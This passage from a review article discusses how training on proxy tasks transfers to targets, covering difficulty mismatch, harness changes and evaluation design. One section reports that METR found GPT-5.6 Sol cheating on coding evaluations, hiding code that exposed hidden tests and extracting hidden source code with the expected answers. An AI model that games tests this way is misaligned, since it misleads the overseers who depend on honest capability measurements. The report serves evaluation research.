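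The researchers calculate how many held-out requirements such a test needs. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and developers want to detect a model that exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on over 5% of all requirements. By the researchers' formulas, if the test uses 120 randomly chosen requirements with 35 new examples each, such a model has at most a 5% chance of passing all 120. Measuring how much worse a model does on new requirements than on its training requirements takes more requirements, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the desired accuracy.

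The guarantee applies only if developers draw the held-out requirements independently from a collection that represents what they want. A single team may overlook the same problem in every requirement it writes, in which case writing more won't reveal it. Developers who use the results to choose between models also need a new set of requirements for the final test. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a model must train on before it does well on new ones. Their method also doesn't work for tasks that can't be graded, because every requirement needs a score.

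### Separating feedback from final scores

*PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a simpler form of separation to AI agents that choose training data for other models. An agent searches a public library for data on mathematics, science, medicine, finance and coding. A standard procedure then fine-tunes a small model on the agent's selection, and the agent sees the model's answers and scores on a set of feedback questions. The agent revises its selection this way over five rounds. The final scores come from different questions, which the agent never sees.

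The researchers tested three agents, each with three small models. They chose the round with the highest feedback score and compared its final scores with those of the untrained model. Claude Code with Opus 5 raised the final scores by 2.3 points on average and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.6, while CheetahClaw with a DeepSeek model lowered them by 0.3. The largest gain was in medicine, where one model improved from 23.7 to 38.5, partly because it learned to end its answers with an option letter.

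The results show little sign that optimising a proxy pulls it away from its target. In the one combination plotted round by round, feedback and final scores moved in the same direction. On coding, the final score rose by as much as 11 points, while the feedback score stayed within 3 points of its starting value.

Later rounds often undid earlier gains. In seven of the nine combinations, the feedback score peaked before the last round, and 24 of the 35 final scores in those seven were lower in the last round than in the peak round. But the average feedback score fell too, whereas over-optimisation would have raised it while the final scores fell. The agents were therefore choosing worse data.

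Five rounds may also be too little optimisation to expose a gap. In four of the five subjects, all but coding, the feedback and final questions come from the same benchmark. In those subjects, the test can show whether an agent has fitted the training data to particular questions, but not whether the benchmark is a poor measure of a field such as medicine or finance.

### Cheating on the target evaluation

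A target evaluation's scores can be unreliable even if the evaluation is kept out of training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had trouble scoring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). It was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. The test included more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

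METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

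| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Counting cheating as failure may hide tasks the model could have solved honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for skills the model may not have. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, but based that judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

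This is close to adversarial Goodhart, which Gao and colleagues left out of their curves because their models were too weak for it. It also makes transfer harder to interpret. If proxy training makes a model cheat more often on the target but leaves its skills unchanged, the measured transfer may be positive if cheating counts as success and negative if it counts as failure. METR adds that harness prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so two laboratories could reach different conclusions even with the same scoring rule.

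## Mismatch in difficulty

The tasks that developers most want a model to do are often hard, and good examples of them are scarce. A generator can produce any number of easy problems, and people can check the answers, so it matters whether training on easy tasks improves performance on hard ones. Transfer from hard tasks to easy ones matters too, because a developer who trains only on hard problems still wants the model to handle simple ones.

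The views in the earlier sections imply different effects of a mismatch in difficulty. If training teaches general skills, gains should spread to both easier and harder tasks. If training mainly helps on tasks similar to the training tasks, gains should shrink as the gap in difficulty widens. If transfer depends on the starting model, the most useful training problems should be those the model already solves some of the time, regardless of how hard people find them.

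### What makes a task difficult

Researchers can measure a question's difficulty by asking people to rate it or by looking up the school grade it was written for. They can also count the steps in its solution, or its distractors, which are irrelevant people, objects or facts. Another method is to test many models and treat a question as hard if most of them get it wrong.

Human measures of difficulty often disagree with how hard questions are for models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compared several human measures with difficulty for models, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the questions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition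 problems. Longer answers went with harder questions on MATH (0.56) but with easier ones on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam (−0.28).

This may be one reason earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions. Kordi and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues (2024), who found that training on easy data was almost as good for hard questions as training on hard data. Pikus and colleagues (2025) found that RL worked best on the hardest examples, while Ding and colleagues (2024) found that training helped most on questions of similar difficulty. If people choose the "hard" questions, many of them may be easy for a model, in which case success on them is weak evidence of transfer from easy to hard.

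### Fine-tuning on one level at a time

Kordi and colleagues defined difficulty entirely by how models perform. They used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, which gives each question *i* a difficulty β and each test-taker *j*, here a language model, an ability θ. The probability of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. The fitting procedure estimates the abilities and difficulties that best explain the observed answers. When every model has answered every question, ranking the questions by estimated difficulty gives the same order as ranking them by the share of models that got them right.

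The answers came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that tested models on standard benchmarks. Six datasets each had results from 4,354 to 5,870 models. The researchers checked the difficulty rankings on newer Qwen3 models, whose results were not used to create them, and found that accuracy fell steadily from the easiest questions to the hardest.

They then divided each dataset into ten equal bins by difficulty, used SFT to train a model on one bin, and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this for every bin with seven Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

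Gains were usually largest in the bins next to the training bin and shrank with distance. On MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest bin did well on nearby bins but got much worse from about the middle of the scale. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins lowered scores on easy questions below those of the untrained model. However, school science questions showed almost no transfer in any direction, and GSM8K showed moderate transfer for Qwen models but little for Llama.

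These results fit the view that gains stay close to the training tasks, but some of the bins are very small. The smallest dataset has 756 questions, or about 76 per bin, so a score near 50% has a standard error of almost 6 points. The MMLU-Pro pattern is more trustworthy because each bin has about 1,200 questions. The hardest bins may also contain a larger share of questions with wrong reference answers, since good models would appear to fail those. Training on such questions would hurt performance for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

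### Reinforcement learning on hard problems

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion about hard training data. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort MATH problems into five levels, from applying a basic rule (Level 1) to reasoning from axioms (Level 5). They then trained two Qwen2.5 models with RLVR on one level at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent on a test set with equal numbers of problems from each level.

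| Model | Trained on | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Nothing further | 92.5 | 87.5 | 77.5 | 65.0 | 22.5 | 69.0 |
| 3B | Level 1 | 97.5 | 82.5 | 75.0 | 72.5 | 32.5 | 72.0 |
| 3B | Level 3 | 97.5 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 72.5 | 45.0 | 77.0 |
| 3B | Level 5 | 95.0 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 75.0 | 47.5 | 78.5 |
| 7B | Nothing further | 97.5 | 87.5 | 82.5 | 77.5 | 50.0 | 79.0 |
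| 7B | Level 1 | 97.5 | 90.0 | 82.5 | 75.0 | 50.0 | 79.0 |
| 7B | Level 3 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 77.5 | 50.0 | 79.0 |
| 7B | Level 5 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 52.5 | 81.5 |

In this test, training on the hardest level gave the best average for both models and did not lower the score at any level. However, the smaller model's score stayed the same at Level 2, and the larger model's stayed the same at Levels 1 and 3.

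Chen and colleagues conclude that skills transfer from hard problems to easy ones, but not from easy problems to hard ones. Part of their evidence is a separate test on the training problems themselves, in which the 7B model scored 94.5% on Level 1 after training on Level 5, but only 52.0% on Level 5 after training on Level 1. Before any training, the model scored 95.5% on Level 1 and 52.0% on Level 5, so this comparison mainly shows that Level 1 problems are easier.

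The 3B results in the table are better evidence. Training on Level 5 raised Level 5 accuracy by 25 points without lowering accuracy on Level 1. Training on Level 1 also raised Level 5 accuracy, by 10 points, so training on easy problems partly transferred to hard ones.

The scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 problems per level and a standard error of about 8 points for a score near 50%. The larger model's gains of 2.5 to 5 points therefore amount to one or two more problems solved. The researchers also used this test set to choose which version of each trained model to report, which tends to inflate the scores.

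### Whether the training method explains the conflict

Kordi and colleagues used SFT and Chen and colleagues used RLVR, which may explain why their results differ. Copying someone else's answers in SFT can replace a better method the model already has. This is less of a risk with RLVR, because it reinforces the model's own solutions.

Chen and colleagues' other results support this explanation. On the full MATH benchmark, RLVR raised the 7B model's score from 68.8% to 74.0%, while SFT lowered it to 23.6% with the official question-and-answer pairs and to 42.0% with a teacher's detailed reasoning. Even SFT on the test questions themselves lowered it to 64.2%. A gap in difficulty can't have caused that loss, so some of the negative results in the ten-bin study may also have come from SFT itself.

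SFT is unlikely to be the full explanation, because a general drop in performance from copying answers would not necessarily grow with the difficulty gap. The two studies also define "hard" differently. The untrained 3B model already solved 22.5% of the Level 5 test problems, which gives RLVR plenty of successes to reinforce. The hardest bins in the other study contain the questions that the largest share of several thousand models got wrong, so RLVR might have had few successes to reinforce there.

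Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*. They trained small models to find shortest paths on grid maps with some connections blocked. The models first learned the layout of every map from random walks. The researchers then used SFT to teach them shortest paths on one map, and trained some of the models further with RLVR, using a reward of 1 for a valid shortest path and 0 otherwise.

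When the models had to find longer paths than any they were trained on, RLVR never beat the best SFT model. SFT overfitted after many passes through the data and its scores fell sharply, while RLVR remained stable. Models trained with the two methods made nearly identical kinds of error.

In this setting, RLVR made training safer without extending it to harder problems. But SFT had an unusual advantage, because a program can calculate a perfect solution to every path problem. Language models that learn from imperfect written solutions may benefit more from RLVR. The cleanest way to resolve the conflict would be to train the same language model with both methods on the same ten bins.

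### New maps and longer paths

The path experiment also tests the effects of an unfamiliar map and a longer path separately, although the two changes often occur together. Tong and colleagues' best models found the shortest path more than 90% of the time on new maps when the paths were no longer than in training, but success dropped sharply on longer paths, whether the map was new or old.

Small errors at each step could explain part of this, since a longer path has more steps where the model can go wrong. To measure how much, the researchers split each long path into two shorter ones, both within the range of lengths the model was trained on, and tested the model on each one separately.

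| Result | Paths of 21–30 steps | Paths of 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both pieces correct when tested separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole path correct, when both pieces were correct | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The two pieces of each path became only slightly harder to solve. If the model had completed whole paths as reliably as before whenever it could solve both pieces, its success rate would have fallen from 77% to about 71%. It fell to 53%, so most of the drop came from failures on long paths whose pieces the model could solve separately.

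Sampling ten paths and keeping the shortest raised success rates, but they still fell as paths got longer. Adding a few slightly longer examples to the training data worked much better. For paths of 30 steps, examples of 32 or 34 steps making up about 1% of the data raised success to nearly 90%. Examples of 22 or 24 steps helped little, even when they made up 12% of the data, and examples of 80 steps made performance worse.

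This result is encouraging for developers who can obtain even a few examples near the target difficulty. It does not help with targets harder than anything they can generate or check, because the successful remedy extended the training range to include the target.

The failure on longer paths contrasts with the experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue described earlier, in which RL on arithmetic problems also improved results on longer problems. The arithmetic models wrote out their intermediate results, whereas the path models had to produce only a list of moves. Writing out intermediate results may make it easier to extend a familiar procedure, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

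### Longer chains and more distractors

Longer problems in ordinary datasets often contain more irrelevant information. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*. Their generator writes stories in which people sell, lend, break and repair objects. If Alice lends a ball to Bob, Bob returns it, and Alice then sells it to Carol, the story has a depth of 3 for questions about the ball. Exchanges of other objects among the same people add distractors without increasing that depth.

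Ten depths and six levels of distractors gave a grid of 60 cells. The stories supported four types of question:

- Deductive questions ask for the state of an object after a series of events, such as who owns the ball.
- Abductive questions hide an event or starting fact and ask the model to work out what is missing.
- Inductive questions ask for a family relationship that follows from a rule shown in examples.
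- Analogy questions give one pair of relatives and ask the model to complete a matching pair.

The researchers pre-trained a model with 107 million parameters on stories from the easiest eight cells, which had depths of 1 to 4 and the two lowest distractor levels. They then trained copies of it with RL on 15 recipes. Each recipe had 220,000 tasks from a different set of cells, with the same proportions of the four question types. In the final test, an answer counted as correct only if the model's working was also correct.

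The table shows single-attempt accuracy, in percent, for four of the recipes over the whole grid.

| Cells in training | Overall | Deductive | Abductive | Inductive | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chains, all distractor levels | 51.0 | 45.3 | 22.7 | 78.7 | 85.0 |
| All chain lengths, few distractors | 50.3 | 45.2 | 20.2 | 77.0 | 83.5 |
| Both of these sets | 57.5 | 55.9 | 23.5 | 75.9 | 82.3 |
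| All but the eight easiest cells | 58.5 | 56.3 | 17.7 | 82.2 | 86.5 |

Covering both kinds of difficulty worked better than covering one. On questions that the first three models all answered, the combined recipe scored 5.5 points higher than the recipe with short chains and 7.2 points higher than the one with few distractors. Sampling error in the test is too small to explain either gap. Almost all of the gain came from deductive questions, and the abductive results were too close to tell the recipes apart.

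The combined recipe contained no stories with both long chains and many distractors, so a developer may not need to cover every combination of chain length and distractor count to get a broad gain. But training on one kind of difficulty is a poor substitute for training on the other, and a single scale from easy to hard would not show this.

The researchers also compared pass@128 gains inside and outside the cells used for training. For deductive, inductive and analogy questions, the gain outside was about 50% to 70% of the gain inside. This shows substantial transfer to difficulties the model had not practised, although the ratio is not quite retained gain because the two averages come from different cells.

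Performance on abductive questions got worse outside the trained cells. Six of ten recipes tested for this effect produced a statistically clear loss, and none produced a clear gain. The largest loss came from the recipe that trained on all but the eight easiest cells. On those easy stories, the chance of solving an abductive question within 128 attempts fell by 17.9 points, even though the model had learned to answer such questions in pre-training.

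Zhu and colleagues suggest that abduction needs more direct practice because the model has to work backwards, reconstructing the state before and after each event until it finds the gap. Extra distractors create more states that could match. The models also did worst on abductive questions at every size tested, from 51 million to about 1 billion parameters. A model that learns a task poorly has less to transfer to other tasks. This could explain a small gain on those tasks, but not a loss. The same limit would presumably apply to harmful training, so a narrow bad habit would spread less if the model barely learned it.

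Much larger models had a similar weakness on these stories. With three worked examples in its prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 82.7% on deductive questions and 26.5% on abductive ones. Strict marking of each step may explain some of that difference, since the large models had no training in the expected format.

The rankings of recipes are less certain than the narrow error margins imply. Only one model was trained per recipe, so variation between runs could not be measured. Switching to a different architecture of about the same size changed some scores by up to 7.3 points, which is comparable to the gaps between recipes.

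### Raising the difficulty during training

Developers can also change the difficulty during training. In a curriculum, the model starts with easy problems and moves on to harder ones. Zhu and colleagues compared a curriculum with a uniform mixture that included every difficulty from the start, using the same total number of tasks in each.

Training on a uniform mixture of difficulties worked better than training in stages. With three stages from easy to hard, final accuracy was 3.7 points lower than with the mixture when the stages added distractors, and 6.1 points lower when they lengthened the chains. Six stages did worse than three. Going from hard to easy was also worse than the mixture, by 2.0 and 4.3 points. The researchers attribute these losses to forgetting, because each stage dropped the earlier problems, and to having to adapt to each new set.

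Results from adaptive training seem to support the opposite conclusion. Reasoning Gym, the puzzle library described earlier, can make its puzzles harder as the model improves, and its paper reports benefits from doing so. *RLVE* (2025), which trains on many generated environments, adjusts each one's difficulty to the model's current success rate and reports better results than with fixed difficulty.

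The conflict depends partly on what the adaptive method is compared with. An adaptive method saves the attempts that a fixed set would spend on problems far too easy or too hard. Zhu and colleagues gave the model six attempts at each problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 94% chance of failing all six attempts and learning nothing from them. At a 42% success rate, that chance falls to 4%. Before any RL, their model had a 42% success rate on deductive questions with five events and a middling number of distractors, so a uniform mixture could include harder stories without wasting most of its attempts.

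The same reasoning explains why very hard training data worked poorly in their study. Recipes that used only the longest chains or the most distractors were generally weaker than those that used only the middle of the range. Chen and colleagues' success with hard mathematics is compatible with this, since their hardest level was still within the models' reach.

Zhu and colleagues' fixed schedules gave each stage a set share of the budget, whether or not the model had mastered that stage. An adaptive method can wait for the model to improve before moving on, and it can keep some easier problems in the mixture to limit forgetting.

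Differences in compute may explain some of the remaining disagreement. According to Zhu and colleagues, several other studies that favour curricula did not hold the total training budget fixed. A fair comparison would give adaptive and uniform training the same number of attempts. It would also report scores separately for each difficulty level, because an average can rise while performance on the easiest or hardest tasks gets worse.

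## Mismatch in meaning, wording and tools

A proxy task can be as hard as its target but differ from it in meaning, wording and tools. For example, an agent trained on invented customer records may later have to work with real ones, follow instructions written in another style and call tools with different names. These changes should matter little if training teaches a general skill, as when models trained on puzzles about fictional people got better at questions about real people. But if the agent learns habits that only fit the training tasks, even a change of format could undo the gain.

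Proxy tasks can differ from the target evaluation in subject matter, in wording and answer format, or in the harness that supplies the model's prompts and tools. Developers can change the wording or the harness fairly easily, but they may have no way to bring the subject matter closer to the target.

### Coloured shapes and real objects

Image generators often draw the wrong number of objects or put them in the wrong places. Training them to correct this requires a score for every image, but the usual scorers are neural networks that also make mistakes about counts and positions. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* by training on pictures simple enough for an ordinary program to check.

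A typical prompt describes three red circles to the left of two blue squares. The program finds the regions of each colour, classifies them as circles, squares or triangles, and compares their number and position with the prompt. To check "left of", it measures the horizontal distance between the centres of the two groups and gives partial credit if the gap is too small. The task generator places the shapes first and then includes in the prompt only relations that hold among them, so no prompt describes an impossible picture.

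The researchers used RL to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, on 100,000 of the easier prompts. They trained other copies on GenEval2, whose prompts name real objects, and on prompts for images containing text. The table shows some of the results.

| Trained on | GenEval (real objects) | GenEval2 (real objects) | Text in images | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.616 | 0.237 | 0.476 | 5.517 |
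| Coloured shapes | 0.729 | 0.268 | 0.587 | 5.483 |
| GenEval2 prompts | 0.688 | 0.454 | 0.501 | 5.523 |
| Text prompts | 0.625 | 0.225 | 0.962 | 5.477 |
| Shapes and GenEval2 prompts | 0.718 | 0.478 | 0.532 | 5.533 |

Training on shapes raised the GenEval score by 0.113. On 160 ordinary prompts, people preferred the trained model's images to the original model's 71.6% of the time. RL alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because training on text prompts raised the GenEval score by only 0.009.

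The shapes model also beat the GenEval2-trained model on six of nine benchmarks. Its lead on GenEval came from position (0.150), counting (0.103) and giving each object the right colour (0.025), all skills covered in its training on shapes. The two models were about level on the other three GenEval categories, such as drawing a single named object.

Those nine benchmarks exclude GenEval2, where the shapes model did much worse. It gained 0.031 there, compared with 0.217 for the model trained on GenEval2 prompts, so its retained gain was 14%. The two models also learned from different scorers. GenEval2 uses a vision-language model as its judge, so the shapes model may have done well elsewhere partly because its rewards were more accurate. Developers may often have to choose between accurate rewards and similarity to the target, since the tasks that are easiest to check exactly tend to look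 least like the target.

The trained skills do not explain all of the improvement either. The model got better at writing text in images, even though the shapes it trained on contain no letters. It may have learned to follow prompts more closely in general, but the researchers did not test this.

Training on shapes also slightly lowered the model's average aesthetic score, and in one example the model drew a vase as a flat shape without shading. Adding GenEval2 prompts to the training restored the shading and raised the average score above the original model's. The experiment covers only one image generator and one RL algorithm.

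### Wording and answer format

Rewording a task can change which skill the model practises. When training a model to find the right place to click on a screen, an instruction can name the button ("click on plus") or state the goal ("increase the quantity by one"). *Fara-1.5* reports that stating the goal transferred better to complete web tasks, plausibly because people usually tell an agent what they want and leave it to find the button. The paper mentions this only in passing, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

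A model can also fail when the skill stays the same but the format changes. In an extreme case, the puzzle-trained model failed almost every MATH500 problem once the template around the questions changed. Agents have more formats to learn, because each harness has its own way of calling tools. One may use structured function calls, another blocks of code, and a third commands between tags. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, adds that a model can come to depend on the order in which its harness arranges earlier messages, and do worse when another harness rearranges them.

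### From one harness to another

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SKT*, measured how much of a gain remains when the harness changes. They wanted models to make better use of Agent Skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts or templates, that a model can open when needed. They generated 4,000 tasks that depend on these packages and had four stronger models solve them in two harnesses, OpenCode and DeepAgents. They kept only solutions that passed the task's checks and genuinely used every required package.

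The researchers then used SFT to train copies of Qwen3.5-9B on solutions from one harness or both. SkillsBench is a public benchmark of 77 tasks, and SkillEval has 100 new tasks from the researchers' own generator. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the retained gain is how much of the improvement remains when a model is trained in one harness and tested in the other.

| Test | Harness in the test | Untrained | Trained in the other harness | Trained in the same harness | Trained in both | Retained gain |
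|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | OpenCode | 5.80 | 11.60 | 15.79 | 14.24 | 58.1% |
| SkillsBench | DeepAgents | 4.94 | 9.29 | 13.62 | 13.93 | 50.1% |
| SkillEval | OpenCode | 55.24 | about 63.7 | 72.48 | 74.05 | 49.1% |
| SkillEval | DeepAgents | 51.62 | about 61.5 | 70.53 | 69.96 | 52.1% |

In the first row, training in DeepAgents added 5.80 points and training in OpenCode added 9.99, so the first gain was 58.1% of the second. The 50.1% for the reverse direction is not clearly different, because scores varied enough between runs to make each SkillsBench percentage uncertain by roughly 10 points.

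About half the gain therefore depended on the harness, even though the tasks and skill packages were the same. SFT may strengthen this dependence, because a model that copies a teacher's tool calls also picks up the harness's conventions. The half that transferred seems to be mostly skill at using the packages. Training in the same harness raised scores by 9 to 19 points when the packages were available during the test, but by less than 6 points when they were not.

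Using the same harness for training and testing was not enough by itself to improve scores. When the researchers trained a model on OpenCode solutions without checking or repairing the tasks and solutions, then tested it in OpenCode, its scores fell on all four benchmarks.

*OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports weaker transfer between harnesses that differ more. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on everyday office tasks, such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets, using SFT and then RL. They trained one copy only in ZeroClaw, a lightweight harness that lets developers add tools directly, and another in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. OpenClaw and Codex are more elaborate, and in them the model had to learn about the task's tools from separate instruction files. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on one attempt.

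| Trained in | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| All three | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

The untrained model solved almost three times as many tasks in ZeroClaw as in OpenClaw, so a score depends a good deal on the harness as well as the model. Compared with training in all three harnesses, training in ZeroClaw alone produced 35% of the improvement in OpenClaw and 23% of the improvement in Codex.

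### Training in several harnesses

Both experiments suggest remedying the mismatch by training in every harness the model will have to use. In SKT, the model trained in both harnesses stayed within 3 points of the specialist in all eight comparisons across four benchmarks, and scored higher in three comparisons. In *OpenForgeRL*, training in all three harnesses slightly improved the ZeroClaw score.

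Developers cannot train in harnesses that do not exist yet, so they also need to know whether training in varied harnesses helps with unfamiliar ones. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They divided a harness into five parts (the system prompt, the tools, the format of tool results, the handling of earlier messages and the workflow) and made three versions of each, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. One version of the tools, for example, replaced informative names with meaningless ones and added decoy tools that did nothing.

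The researchers chose 18 of the 243 combinations so that every pair of versions from two different parts appeared together equally often. They trained Qwen3 models with RL in either one harness or all 18, for the same number of steps. They tested the models on 18 other combinations and on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, which was not built from these parts. The table gives the average percentage success rates over three benchmarks for models trained with GRPO.

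| Model | Tested in | Untrained | Trained in 1 harness | Trained in 18 harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | New combinations | 19.3 | 31.1 | 40.9 |
| 4B | Claude Code | 24.5 | 28.6 | 37.2 |
| 30B | New combinations | 30.8 | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| 30B | Claude Code | 32.0 | 35.4 | 41.2 |

The Claude Code results are more convincing than those on the "new" combinations, because the models had already seen every part of those combinations. Training in varied harnesses barely lowered performance in the original harness. On one benchmark, the 30B model scored 59.6 in that harness after training in 18 harnesses and 59.8 after training in it alone. Varied training also gave better results with a second RL algorithm, though by a smaller margin for the 4B model.

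With the same training budget, the 4B model did worse after training in all 243 harnesses than in the balanced set of 18 chosen harnesses, even though the 243 included the very combinations in the test. A random set of 18 also did worse than the balanced set. Less practice with individual versions of a part does not explain the larger set's worse result, because each version appears in a third of the 243 harnesses and a third of the balanced set. Even training in three harnesses, which together used every version once, gave about three quarters of the improvement in Claude Code on the two benchmarks where the researchers tried this.

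Training in a more realistic harness did not help much either. Models trained with RL in OpenClaw, a full product, averaged 33.4 and 36.3 in Claude Code, while those trained in the 18 simple harnesses averaged 37.2 and 41.2. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the developers also start with a minimal harness and derive many small variants from it. Their reasons are that commercial harnesses steer the model with many instructions and safeguards, and that their parts are too closely connected to vary easily one at a time.

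*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding 1.3 billion tokens of examples from several coding harnesses to SFT, then running RL in the same harness that customers use. The developers say using several harnesses improved generalisation, but they base this on internal evaluations.

After varied training, a model's performance still depends on the harness. *Harness-S* (2026) trains a model to keep, in its original harness, the abilities that other versions of the harness brought out. This worked better in Claude Code and OpenClaw than training on a fixed mixture of harnesses, but the model still scored lower in both than in its original harness.

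### Copies of real websites

Some tasks require a model to learn the subject matter itself. Counting works the same way for circles and cats, but filtering a search on GitHub requires some familiarity with GitHub. *Fara-1.5* therefore uses working copies of four websites. A coding agent built each copy, with its own server and database, from recordings of people using the site. Each copy was reviewed by people over several rounds and filled with realistic data.

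They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on successful attempts at tasks in the copies, then tested it on the live sites. The table compares its success rates, in percent, with those of the control model, which was trained only on unrelated sites.

| Training | Allrecipes | Apple | Hugging Face | GitHub | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sites | 87.5 | 68.8 | 59.5 | 75.6 | 73.4 |
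| Unrelated sites and copies | 92.5 | 81.3 | 73.0 | 85.4 | 83.4 |

Training on the copies helped on all four sites, even though the live versions had advertisements, delays and different layouts. Judging by the scores, each site seems to have had only about 40 tasks, so the combined gain of 10 points is more reliable than the gain on any single site. Some of that combined gain may still come from the extra training.

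The copies reproduced each site's features, data and general appearance together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. A useful follow-up would use copies that keep a site's features but change its appearance, or the reverse. If features matter most, developers could skip much of the work of making copies look right.

### Why BabyAI training failed elsewhere

An environment's interface and its tasks usually change together, so it is hard to tell which one caused a failure. Researchers disagree about this in the case of BabyAI, a simple grid world where an agent follows instructions such as going to a red ball.

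Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two Qwen2.5 models with RL on one of five environments at a time. The environments included WebShop (online shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in a text version of Minecraft) and ALFWorld (household chores). On average, the 7B model gained 41.5 points on the environment it trained on and 3.4 points on the other four.

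Some transfer was much larger. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.5 points. The researchers attribute this gain to the need for good searches in both tasks. But training on BabyAI cut the same score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI is the only one of the five that lists the valid actions at every step. Xi and colleagues argue that the model came to depend on this list and could not choose valid actions without it.

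Their own results fit this explanation poorly. The table shows how BabyAI training changed the scores of both models in the other environments.

| Tested on | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 15.3 | 28.4 | 28.6 | 10.3 |
| SearchQA | 23.7 | 22.6 | 31.2 | 29.4 |
| TextCraft | 14.5 | 16.8 | 33.6 | 39.3 |
| ALFWorld | 13.2 | 4.5 | 26.6 | 28.1 |

The 7B model's scores rose in TextCraft and ALFWorld, which don't provide a list, which suggests that it had not become dependent on the list. The 3B model trained with the same list and nearly doubled its WebShop score. The 7B model's drop on WebShop is probably not a fluke of one training run, because training on TextCraft and then BabyAI also gave a much lower WebShop score than training on TextCraft alone (23.0 compared with 38.3).

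A replication by students for a university course tested the explanation directly. The students trained the 3B model on BabyAI either with the list of valid actions at every step or with only a few fixed examples of valid actions. The two versions improved almost equally on BabyAI, from 27.3% to 32.1% with the list and to 32.3% without it. Both kept most of their ability when the students withheld the list during testing. On ALFWorld, both scored 1.3%, the same as the untrained model, and adding a list of valid actions did not help.

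The students conclude that the structure of the tasks is to blame. BabyAI rewards going straight to a visible object, while a chore in ALFWorld may require searching several rooms, heating or cleaning an object and then putting it somewhere else. In one attempt to heat an apple, the trained model looked in the fridge, found no apple and picked up a potato instead.

This is a plausible account of that failure, but the replication can't settle the dispute. It included neither WebShop nor the 7B model, the combination that produced the large drop. A score of 1.3% on ALFWorld also leaves almost no room to detect a loss. The students' training raised the BabyAI score by only 5 points, compared with 25 for the 3B model in the original study, and a model that has learned so little may not have had time to become dependent on anything. The 7B model's losses on WebShop could come from the list, from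 BabyAI's short tasks or from something else. Separating these causes would require training that model with and without the list.

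## Whether data without meaning helps language models

Most of the proxy tasks described so far share some words, objects or tools with their targets, and nearly all of the models had learned from ordinary text before they trained on the proxy tasks. Pre-pretraining removes both advantages. A new model trains first on synthetic sequences that contain no words or facts, and then on natural text. If the sequences help it learn English, either their structure transfers or any early training would have helped as much.

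### Brackets, grids and sorted lists

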